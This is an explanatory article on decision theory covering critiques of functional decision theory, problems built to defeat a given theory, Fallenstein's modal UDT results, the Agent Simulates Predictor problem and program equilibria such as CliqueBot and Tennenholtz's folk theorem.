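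Two agents can also both follow FDT without computing the same function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, says in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) that two agents who know they are following FDT cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because each runs the same decision procedure. But the FDT rule takes the agent's own probabilities and graph as inputs, which may differ between the two.

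Yudkowsky and Soares treat such a difference as important in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives most of them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Her graph has one variable for what FDT returns if she likes smoking and another for what it returns if she doesn't, and setting one leaves the other unchanged. Two prisoners with slightly different tastes would both defect if they were modelled this way, with no further arrow between them. The graph method therefore seems to need some allowance for similar procedures, but Arbital concedes that the method may not handle anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

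### Calculators with opposite signs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If "−" means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If "−" marks positive numbers there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that the physical facts don't favour either reading. If he is right, whether a predictor who simulates you is running your algorithm, and therefore what functional decision theory advises, depends on how someone chooses to interpret her symbols.

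A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning they match once you relabel their outputs. If your simulation says "deux boîtes" where you say "two boxes", you can still compare what happens when you both choose one box with what happens when you both choose two. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) develops this idea. Two functions are isomorphic if invertible relabellings of their inputs and outputs turn one into the other. The agent gives some probability to the world responding as the isomorphism implies, and she follows CDT unless an isomorphism offers her a better expected result.

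This answers the case of the minus signs, as the contrary twin shows. You can say that she runs the agent's algorithm with the labels "C" and "D" swapped, or a different algorithm that reverses the answer. Either way, the twin cooperates if the agent's procedure returns D, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The FDT agent needs to know how her counterpart's physical move varies with her own output, and she can know this without deciding whether to call their algorithms the same.

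But an isomorphism doesn't by itself establish that anything varies. If you consider only this dilemma, the twin and CooperateBot each return one answer to one question, and some relabelling will match any such pair. If you require a match over many inputs, the problem of the near-twin returns, since she matches everywhere except in this dilemma.

MacAskill also gives a broader version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and many such mappings exist for any process. Part of the US economy might happen to map onto the FDT algorithm. An agent who imagined her algorithm returning a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is irrelevant to whether she should take one box.

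The commenter would consider only the interpretations relevant to the problem, but doesn't explain what makes them relevant. A natural restriction is to allow only mappings that someone could write down before knowing the outputs. That would exclude a mapping of the economy constructed afterwards to fit, but not one that held by luck and could have been written down in advance. Abram Demski, who defends LDT in the same comments, agrees that a satisfactory account should not have MacAskill's consequence, and calls the indeterminacy a big challenge. He adds that he needs facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering.

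MacAskill raises a related objection about predictors who don't simulate the agent. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and a predictor fills the box according to nationality. She does better than chance without running anything like the agent's procedure. MacAskill says that, on the most natural reading, FDT then recommends two-boxing, although he thinks the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes her prediction. Several commenters think two-boxing is correct here, because giving up the $1,000 doesn't change the agent's nationality. Demski is less sure that the prediction is entirely independent of the agent's choice. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children, and the agent is one of them, then imagining that the agent one-boxes may mean imagining that the others do too. This might or might not be enough to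 change the predictor's view of Scots.

MacAskill adds that a physical process could become more like a predictor in tiny steps, and that FDT's advice would suddenly switch at one of them. His critics point out that this can happen under any theory. If one hotel's price slowly rises past another's, you switch hotels at a definite moment. The comparison works if the dependence increases gradually, as q does in the calculation above. But if a system either computes the agent's function or doesn't, one small physical change would greatly alter the expected payoffs, and the hotel would be a poor comparison.

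### Supposing a false sum

A function could not have returned a different output on the same input. If the agent's procedure returns C, then "my procedure returns D" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". FDT requires her to suppose it anyway. Schwarz asks why, in this problem, she shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses D". That could have been true, since agents who choose D are possible.

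The paper discusses a similar proposal called FDT′. The agent asks what would happen if she used some other decision function f, and then imitates whichever f does best. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor has predicted her actual function, d. For the prediction to change with her choice, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. This brings back the supposition she was trying to avoid.

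Their reply is weaker when the predictor has studied the agent. If the agent had been a different kind of person at the time, the predictor would have seen that and predicted accordingly, and we can suppose this without supposing any false mathematics. The twin is a better case for FDT. The agent's character doesn't cause her twin's, so if she supposes only that she herself is different, her twin's move stays the same and defecting still pays $1,000 more. She could instead suppose a change in whatever made the two of them alike, such as their genes and upbringing. But two agents on opposite sides of the universe who arrived at the same procedure independently have no common history to change. FDT's supposition covers them because it is about the function itself, but it isn't obvious that Schwarz's alternative does.

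That gives FDT a reason to suppose something false, but Schwarz also doubts that anyone knows how to make such a supposition. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent reasons in this way from "my procedure returns D", she can conclude both that her twin defects and that her twin cooperates. MacAskill has a similar worry. When he tries to imagine the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines laws of nature so different that there are no atoms.

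Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. This comparison helps with an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her procedure returns. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want her to use the supposition when she is almost certain of the answer, and a mathematician who has just proved a conjecture is in a different position from one who is still wondering whether it is true.

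Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. The agent gives her supposition probability one while remaining certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it is false. Demski replies that logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, goes a long way towards meeting this concern. He concedes that researchers have so far only used it to get something closer to EDT. He would regard the difficulty as damning if another theory could avoid it, but he thinks that CDT and EDT must eventually face it too. Schwarz, who sees nothing impossible in what a causal theorist imagines, would disagree.

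His remaining worry is whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns something different in this problem may assume that it returns the same as before in other problems. If she may not, she might choose an act here for the sake of a different act in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the other output fixed in their smoking calculation, but they give no general rule for when an agent may do this.

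Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he might well not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father declines and has a much better life, although he exists because his father followed FDT. One commenter objects that the story leads to a regress, since the father's own father must have faced the choice too, and so on. Schwarz answers that he never meant that the father's choice was certain to match the son's, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

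According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), the dispute over FDT's more surprising recommendations has reached an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions. There is more agreement that FDT lacks a rule for drawing logical arrows. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the lack of a similar method for logical arrows is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. The twin dilemma supplies the arrow by stipulating that the two prisoners reason alike.

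## The game that punishes whatever your copy does

A twin helps an FDT agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent knows that her twin will choose whatever she chooses. A game's designer can turn the same fact against her. Take a game with two buttons, left and right. The designer picks a decision theory T and builds a working copy of it into the game, which then runs as follows:

1. The game gives the copy of T a full description of this same game and records which button it chooses.
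2. The player presses a button.
3. The player gets $100 if her button differs from the recorded one, and nothing if it is the same.

Suppose the copy chooses left. Then left pays nothing and right pays $100. The problem is fair, because any two agents who press the same button get the same payoff, whatever their reasons. But a player who follows T also presses left and gets nothing. It wouldn't help if T recommended right, because the copy would then choose right too, and left would pay the $100. A program that always presses right gets the $100 when the copy chooses left.

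The designer can do this to any theory that gives a definite answer, so no such theory does best on every fair problem. The only requirement is that T can reach its answer by reasoning about the description. If T ran the game instead, it would start the copy, which would run the game again, and so on forever.

### Boxes filled for a simulation

The LessWrong user drnickbone introduced problems of this type in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), which targets timeless decision theory (TDT). One of them uses Newcomb's boxes. A truthful predictor announces that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and left it empty otherwise. Box A holds $1,000.

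A TDT agent reasons that her choice will match the simulated agent's, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow that reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held just under $1,000,000, the CDT or EDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

T can win half the time by tossing a fair coin to choose a button, provided the game has no access to the result. Randomising helps less in drnickbone's ten-box problem. The predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't be more than 10%, so a TDT agent can't have more than a 10% chance of getting the money. She does best by giving every box an equal chance. The money is then in box 1, and any other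 agent can work that out. The designer can make the TDT agent's chance as small as they like by adding more boxes.

In the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one person describes a version that gives two theories equal treatment. The predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. These are the average takings for a follower of either theory, depending on what each theory recommends:

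| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Her theory one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Her theory two-boxes** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT one-boxes and CDT two-boxes, so the TDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent averages $501,000. But either theory would earn its followers $499,000 more by one-boxing than by two-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. Another commenter concludes that CDT is making a mistake here but loses less from that mistake than TDT does. On this view, the TDT agent does as well as she can and still finishes $1,000 behind, so finishing richer, which is what the one-boxer's taunt is about, doesn't show that an agent did the best she could.

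### Whether the loser faced the same problem

One complaint about the simulated boxes is that the predictor singles out TDT by name. A commenter imagines "TDT-prime", which is identical to TDT except for some irrelevant difference that shows it isn't the simulated program. TDT-prime would take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

Another commenter illustrates this with two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose source code differs only in a comment giving the program's name. If the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice, Alice has to one-box. Bob can see that he is not the simulated program, so he can two-box without changing what Alice does. drnickbone worries that programs that distinguish themselves this finely would also defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter thinks they could still cooperate there, because each faces a program that differs from itself by one comment,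 so their situations match. In the box problem, Bob and the simulated Alice both read about a simulation of Alice, which is her own program but not his, so their situations differ.

This would help Bob in one game but wouldn't solve the problem for TDT, because the predictor can simulate Bob next time, and then Alice gets the extra $1,000. If the predictor says only that the simulated agent used TDT, neither program can be sure it isn't the simulated one.

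Another complaint is that the players have different information. Every player except the TDT agent knows that she herself isn't in the simulation. The TDT agent can't know this because of the theory she runs, and no decision she makes can change that. One commenter therefore denies that the agents face the same problem, and another agrees that this is unfair in a way Yudkowsky's definition doesn't cover.

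LDT's defenders have to be careful with this complaint, because it resembles the one causal theorists make about Newcomb's problem. Wells also said that the poorer agent never had the richer agent's opportunities. An LDT theorist can still point to a difference. In Newcomb's problem, she would say, a two-boxer would have found the million if his decision procedure had returned "one box", whereas in the button game a follower of T would have lost whatever T had returned. But this reply supposes that a fixed procedure returns something other than what it does, and Schwarz and MacAskill doubt that anyone can make sense of that.

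Yudkowsky and Soares mention the button game with a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, inside it as an obstacle to defining fairness. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a matching game called "act differently from Carl". The two tie, since each loses their own game. The same comparison favours Fiona in the game with the simulated boxes. A simulated CDT agent takes both boxes by the dominance argument, so box B stays empty and Carl gets $1,000, while Fiona gets $1,000,000 in her own version. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way of turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

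A definition of fairness could also rule out deception. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adopts such a rule because no theory does best if a predictor can deceive agents about which problem they are in. In one of its examples, FDT loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is facing Newcomb's problem. This rule doesn't exclude the button game, because the player and the copy receive the same accurate description.

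### The argument in symbols

Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem, using a branch of mathematics called provability logic. It needs only a few symbols:

- □φ means that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves the sentence φ.
- ¬ means "not", φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ", and φ ↔ ψ means that φ and ψ are both true or both false.
- ⊥ is a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.
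- GL ⊢ φ means that GL, the standard logic for reasoning about □, proves φ.

An agent's action is a list of sentences a = (a₁, …, aₘ), where a₁ says that the agent takes action 1, and so on. Exactly one of them is true. A decision problem is a list P(a) = (P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a)), where P₁(a) says that an agent who acts as a describes gets the best outcome, P₂(a) says that she gets the next best, and so on down. Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if

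GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a and b are the actions of any two agents. The formula means that GL can prove that if the two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. A problem passes this test if the agent's action appears in P only outside the □ symbol. The outcome then depends on what the agent does and not on what PA can prove about her.

A problem can fail by paying an agent only if PA proves that she takes action 1. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so both take action 1. PA can prove that the first agent does, but to prove that the second does, it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So only the first agent gets paid, although both have the same output.

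A decision theory is also a list of sentences, T(u), that say what the agent does in a problem whose outcomes are u. The outcomes may appear only inside the □ symbol, so the agent can prove things about the problem but cannot run it. This avoids the endless loop described above. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such theory, called a "modal" decision theory, takes a definite action on every problem.

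With two actions and two outcomes, Fallenstein's "evil" problem for T is the button game:

P₁(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)
P₂(a) = (a ↔ B)

B is the action that T takes on this same problem. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a B exists, even though the definition looks circular. The player's action a appears only outside the □ symbol, so the problem is provably extensional. When T plays, a is the same as B, so T gets a worse outcome than an agent that always takes the other action.

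### A theory that is best on each problem

Fallenstein also proved a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It concerns modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT), which chooses by searching for proofs. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none for any action, it moves on to the next best outcome, and if it never finds a proof for any outcome, it takes action 1.

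By the optimality theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. Each action in such a problem leads to the same outcome for every agent. The new axiom can list these outcomes, so that modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome.

If action 3 doesn't pay a million, modal UDT can't first find a proof of "If I take action 3, I get a million." This sentence is true of any agent that doesn't take action 3, even if action 3 pays nothing. But if modal UDT found a proof of it first, it would stop searching and take action 3. Since PA and the new axiom prove only truths, it would then get a million, which contradicts the assumption that action 3 doesn't pay a million.

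The two results are consistent because adding an axiom changes the theory. Every version of modal UDT fails on some problem, but for every provably extensional problem, some version does as well as possible. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

In the button game, suppose left is action 1 and the copy inside the game is modal UDT using PA alone. The copy presses left, but PA can't prove that it does, because PA is too weak to rule out that the copy's search finds a misleading proof first. A stronger version of modal UDT, with the added axiom ¬□□⊥, which says that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, can prove that the copy presses left, so it presses right and wins. The designer can then put this stronger version into a new game, where it loses. The axiom doesn't have to be tailored to each game, since one of the form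 ¬□□…□⊥ is enough if it has enough boxes.

Fallenstein later sharpened the theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory if its axioms can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. On its own evil problem, modal UDT can never meet this condition. If it could prove that the rival's action wins, it would take that action, and the action would lose because its copy would take it too.

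This supports the view that a rival wins an evil problem by knowing more, not by choosing more wisely. A rival that works out what the copy does has to reason for longer than the copy or from stronger axioms, and it would be surprising if that never helped. However, the program that always presses right does no reasoning. It wins because its fixed answer happens to suit this game, and it would lose a game built around a theory that presses right. Neither kind of win is evidence that modal UDT chose badly with the axioms it had, though both kinds of winner get more money.

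### When the predictor relies on proof

The optimality theorem covers games that run the agent and respond to her output. It doesn't cover games that respond to what someone can prove about that output, as many predictors would. There is a simple pair of problems on which no modal decision theory does best in both. The agent can take action X or action Y, and each problem has a good outcome and a bad one:

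- In problem 1, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that she takes X.
- In problem 2, she gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that she takes Y.

Each problem is easy by itself. An agent that always takes X gets the good outcome in problem 1, and an agent that always takes Y gets it in problem 2. To succeed in both, a theory would have to output X in problem 1 and Y in problem 2, and PA would have to prove that it does.

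If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every sentence beginning with □ would be true. A modal theory refers to the problem only inside □, so it would then take the same action in both problems. PA can prove that this follows from its inconsistency. If PA could also prove that the theory takes different actions in the two problems, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So no modal theory gets the good outcome in both.

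Arbital's definition of fairness for proof-based theories allows payoffs to depend on what others can prove about the agent, so it counts both problems as fair. No modal theory is best across this wider class of fair problems. This limit depends on modal theories having access only to what they can prove about the outcomes. An ordinary program could read the text of the problem and take X if it contains "problem 1" and Y if it contains "problem 2", and PA could easily prove what the program does.

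Modal UDT can also fail on a single problem of this type. Suppose action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, since PA never proves anything false about that agent. But if modal UDT uses PA, it finds a proof that if it takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome, so it takes action 2. That conditional is true only because modal UDT never takes action 1. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about what PA can prove about its own proofs, to show that if modal UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't.

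### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In the problems above, an agent with stronger axioms can often do better. In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed "Agent Simulates Predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem where more computing power makes an agent poorer. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent uses updateless decision theory and has enough power to simulate the predictor completely.

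The agent first works out what the predictor has done. It then treats the contents of box B as fixed, so it concludes that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without following the details, so she leaves box B empty. The agent correctly calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor, and that took only box B for reasons she could understand, would get $1,000,000.

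*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal models to find out where the trouble comes from. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor fills box B if she finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The models differ in who uses which axioms and who has to limit the length of proofs:

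| The agent searches | The predictor searches | What the agent does | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to a length limit | PA, without limit | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| PA, without limit | ZFC, up to a length limit | two-boxes | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it trusts the predictor's reasoning. It can prove in a few steps that PA proves "the agent one-boxes" exactly when the agent does one-box, so one-boxing leads to a full box. The agent finds this proof before it has traced everything the predictor does, so it one-boxes. PA can then prove that the agent one-boxes by following the agent's calculation to the end, and the predictor fills the box.

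When they swap, the agent can trace the predictor's whole search. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that any action pays more. The agent therefore two-boxes either way. The predictor can prove this quickly in ZFC, so she leaves the box empty. Extra computing power hurts the agent in this model, although stronger axioms helped it in the other one.

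A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the losing agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and an agent with no reason to trust its predictor might be right to two-box. The commenter still finds the result worrying, because the agent proves that one-boxing would get it nothing and can't prove that one-boxing would get it a million. An agent might avoid this by spending its first few steps looking for a proof that one-boxing leads to a full box, and acting on that proof before it works out what the predictor has actually done, even though it could easily work that out.

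People on LessWrong have disagreed about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem. Some argue that it isn't, because the predictor can't foresee every agent's choice. Suppose one agent always takes one box, and another takes one box after a calculation so long that the predictor finds no proof of what it will do. The first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, though both made the same choice, so the problem isn't extensional by Fallenstein's definition.

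Others reply that the problem resembles real situations. In bargaining, a player who can't predict her opponent may simply make a large demand, and an opponent who predicts it perfectly may give way. (There is also an argument, based on a rock with a nine-dollar demand painted on it, that no agent wins everywhere.) They would prefer a theory that does well on the problems agents are likely to meet, and they see little use in a definition that excuses a theory from this one. A critic suspects that a theory that did well on Agent Simulates Predictor would do badly elsewhere. The reply is that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use whichever theory suits it. This would help with some problems, but the combined theory would still have its own evil problem.

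Another defence is to repeat the problem many times, with a predictor who learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, however complicated the agent's source code was, so only the policy would matter in the long run. Repetition makes the problem fairer, but it also changes the problem by giving an agent that cares about later rounds an ordinary causal reason to one-box, since its choice today affects tomorrow's prediction.

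The argument about complicated agents doesn't explain why the updateless agent loses, because the predictor correctly proves that it will two-box. Among agents whose choices she can prove, those who one-box get $1,000,000 and those who two-box get $1,000. The problem may be unfair to an agent whose one-boxing she couldn't foresee, but the updateless agent gets only $1,000 because it two-boxes.

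## The program that cooperates only with its own text

The updateless agent in Agent Simulates Predictor loses money because it works out what its predictor has done. A much simpler program for the Prisoner's Dilemma makes no attempt to work out what its opponent will do. It compares the opponent's source with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical, character for character:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
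    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Critch (2016) calls it IsMeBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

When two CliqueBots play each other, their texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If one designer submits a program with a different text instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates. The designer loses at least 2 points by switching, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with an exact copy, which cooperates back. It gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DefectBot.

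A CliqueBot defects against an FDT agent with different source code whatever she does, just as DefectBot would, so she defects and gets 0. Another CliqueBot would get 2 against it.

### How the idea developed

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport gave an argument for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that resembles the one about the twin prisoners. It replaces the twins with two players who will reach the same answer because both are completely rational and know everything about the situation.

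Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the people with programs so that he could examine this argument without getting into free will and backwards causation. He borrowed an idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a program's text as a number. Binmore thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

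Howard imagined a tournament in which players cannot recognise individuals but can read each other's programs. If two programs each try to simulate the other before choosing a reply, neither ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Howard's alternative, which he called MIRROR, is CliqueBot. He put five copies of it in a tournament with five programs that always defect, and every player met every other player once. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1, so each defector scored 9 and each MIRROR player scored 13.

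Howard also had to show that a program can recognise its own text. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. His program instead has two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The instructions check whether the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and continues with the same text in quotation marks. He wrote the program in English and in BASIC, where 18 lines of instructions are followed by 18 lines of data that repeat them.

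As his article was going to press, Howard discovered that an unpublished 1984 paper by Preston McAfee had established the same result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein covered games between programs in a 1998 book. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites both that book and the 2004 paper that named program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers are deciding whether to let the public use their private disk space. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, and a program that compares the two program files leads both to open their space. Tennenholtz then extends the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in general.

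### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Folk theorems originally concerned repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain many outcomes. Tennenholtz showed that programs can also sustain many outcomes in a game played only once.

The theorem needs a measure of how severely the other players can punish player i. Her threat point is the lowest payoff they can hold her to when she makes the best reply to what they do:

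vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here sᵢ is her strategy and s₋ᵢ lists everyone else's. Strategies may be mixed, meaning a player chooses actions at random with set probabilities, independently of the other players. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, and individually rational if every player gets at least her threat point. The theorem is that a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when the payoffs are feasible and individually rational.

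To prove that all such payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz has every player submit the same program. It contains a table with each player's part in the target outcome and, for every player i, the strategies that the others should use to punish i. When the program runs for player j, it does the following:

1. It compares the text of every other player's program with its own.
2. If player i's text is different, it plays j's part in punishing i.
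3. If all the texts match, it plays j's part in the target outcome.

The program can look up which player it is acting for, so identical texts can take different actions. A player who submits anything else gets at most her threat point, which is no better than her payoff in the target outcome. The program has no loops, so it always halts.

With two players, the other half of the theorem follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees her at least her threat point whatever her opponent does. She could submit a constant program that plays this strategy, so no equilibrium gives her less.

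In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 0. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q. Every choice of p and q that leaves both players with at least 0 gives a program equilibrium:

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| half the time | always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
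| a third of the time | always | 2.67 | 0 |
| never | never | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 accepts 0.5 in the second row because any other text would get her at most 0. So under the theorem, players who can read each other's programs can cooperate fully, but they can also get stuck with a very uneven split.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) treats submitting a program as one kind of conditional commitment. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price is another. Such commitments can fail to determine an outcome. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching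 and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits both commitments.

Their model avoids this by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment. CliqueBot works the same way, since it responds to a text that already exists when the game starts, not to an action that may depend on CliqueBot's own. The commitments are also voluntary, because each player can play the original game without one.

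Kalai and colleagues also extend the range of possible payoffs. Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, which can lower their payoffs. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together. The opera is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, football is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and they get nothing if they go to different places. If they randomise independently and want equal payoffs, they can average at most 0.75 each, because they often miss each other. They would average 1.5 each if they tossed one coin and both followed the result.

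The players in the commitment model can produce the coin toss themselves with a jointly controlled lottery. Each friend picks heads or tails at random, and they go to the opera if the picks match and to football if they don't. Neither can shift the odds while the other picks fairly. With this lottery, players in a two-player game can use commitments to achieve every individually rational payoff that they could reach by coordinating their random choices.

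Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) dropped Tennenholtz's restriction to programs without loops and reduced a player's payoff according to how long her program ran. According to Critch, the paper's programs are about as fragile as CliqueBot.

### What comparing text achieves

CliqueBot only checks whether its opponent's text matches its own, so it doesn't have to analyze how the opponent works or prove what it will do. The check is just as easy when the opponent's code is incomprehensible. It takes one pass through the text, so two CliqueBots can't get caught in the endless simulation that Howard described.

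CliqueBot is also hard to fool. Howard compares it with a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity would receive favours and return none. CliqueBot's label is its whole text, so a program that copies the label also copies the behaviour. Recognising a program by its behaviour is less secure. In a well-known tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one program tried to recognise its twin from the first 56 moves, but a mimic could have played those moves and then defected.

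This protection works only if each player runs the program that the other reads. Nakayama therefore assumes in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that players don't lie or cheat. Under that assumption, a population of CliqueBots is stable, because a newcomer with a different text gets at most 0 against each of them, while they get 2 against each other.

### One added comment

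Two CliqueBots can have different texts. Critch points out that an irrelevant change to a copy, such as an added comment, is enough to make the original defect against it, and that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expect a world of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Suppose ten CliqueBots each play the other nine once. If they all have the same text, each gets 18. If five have one text and the other five have the same text with an extra space, each gets 8. If all ten texts differ slightly, each gets 0, the same as ten DefectBots would.

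A comment can do more harm than this, depending on how the programmer adds it. If the programmer adds a comment to program X and also updates the program's record of its own text, the resulting program, New, looks for copies of itself. If the programmer forgets to update the record, the resulting program, Old, still looks for copies of X. In Howard's BASIC program, for example, adding a space to an instruction creates New only if the programmer makes the same change in the data lines.

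| Match | First program gets | Second program gets |
|---|---|---|
| X against X | 2 | 2 |
| New against X | 0 | 0 |
| Old against X | −1 | 3 |
| Old against Old | 0 | 0 |

Old behaves exactly like X, since each cooperates if its input is the text of X and defects otherwise. But when they play each other, Old cooperates and X defects. New differs from X in behaviour as well as text, because it cooperates with New and defects against X. The match between Old and X is therefore a case of treating equivalent programs differently, while the mutual defection between New and X is not quite one. The match between Old and X also shows that two programs with the same behaviour can differ in whether an opponent can exploit them, because the opponent may be reading their text.

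Nakayama proves that every self-recognising program has a counterpart like Old, which cooperates with a program that will never cooperate in return. CliqueBot cannot solve this by cooperating with every program that behaves as it does, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. CliqueBot can, however, easily check whether another program's text is identical to its own.

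Nakayama's compromise is a program that cooperates with its kin, meaning programs that share its ancestor. A designer starts with an ancestor program, and its descendants are all the versions made by adding redundant instructions in specified ways. A fixed algorithm can check whether two programs share an ancestor, so the program can cooperate with infinitely many texts. It still misses some programs that behave identically to it, and programs with different ancestors still defect against each other.

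### Agreeing on a text

One reply is that the players should agree on a standard text before they submit anything. They wouldn't need a court to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed CliqueBot can expect 2 from submitting it too and at most 0 from submitting anything else.

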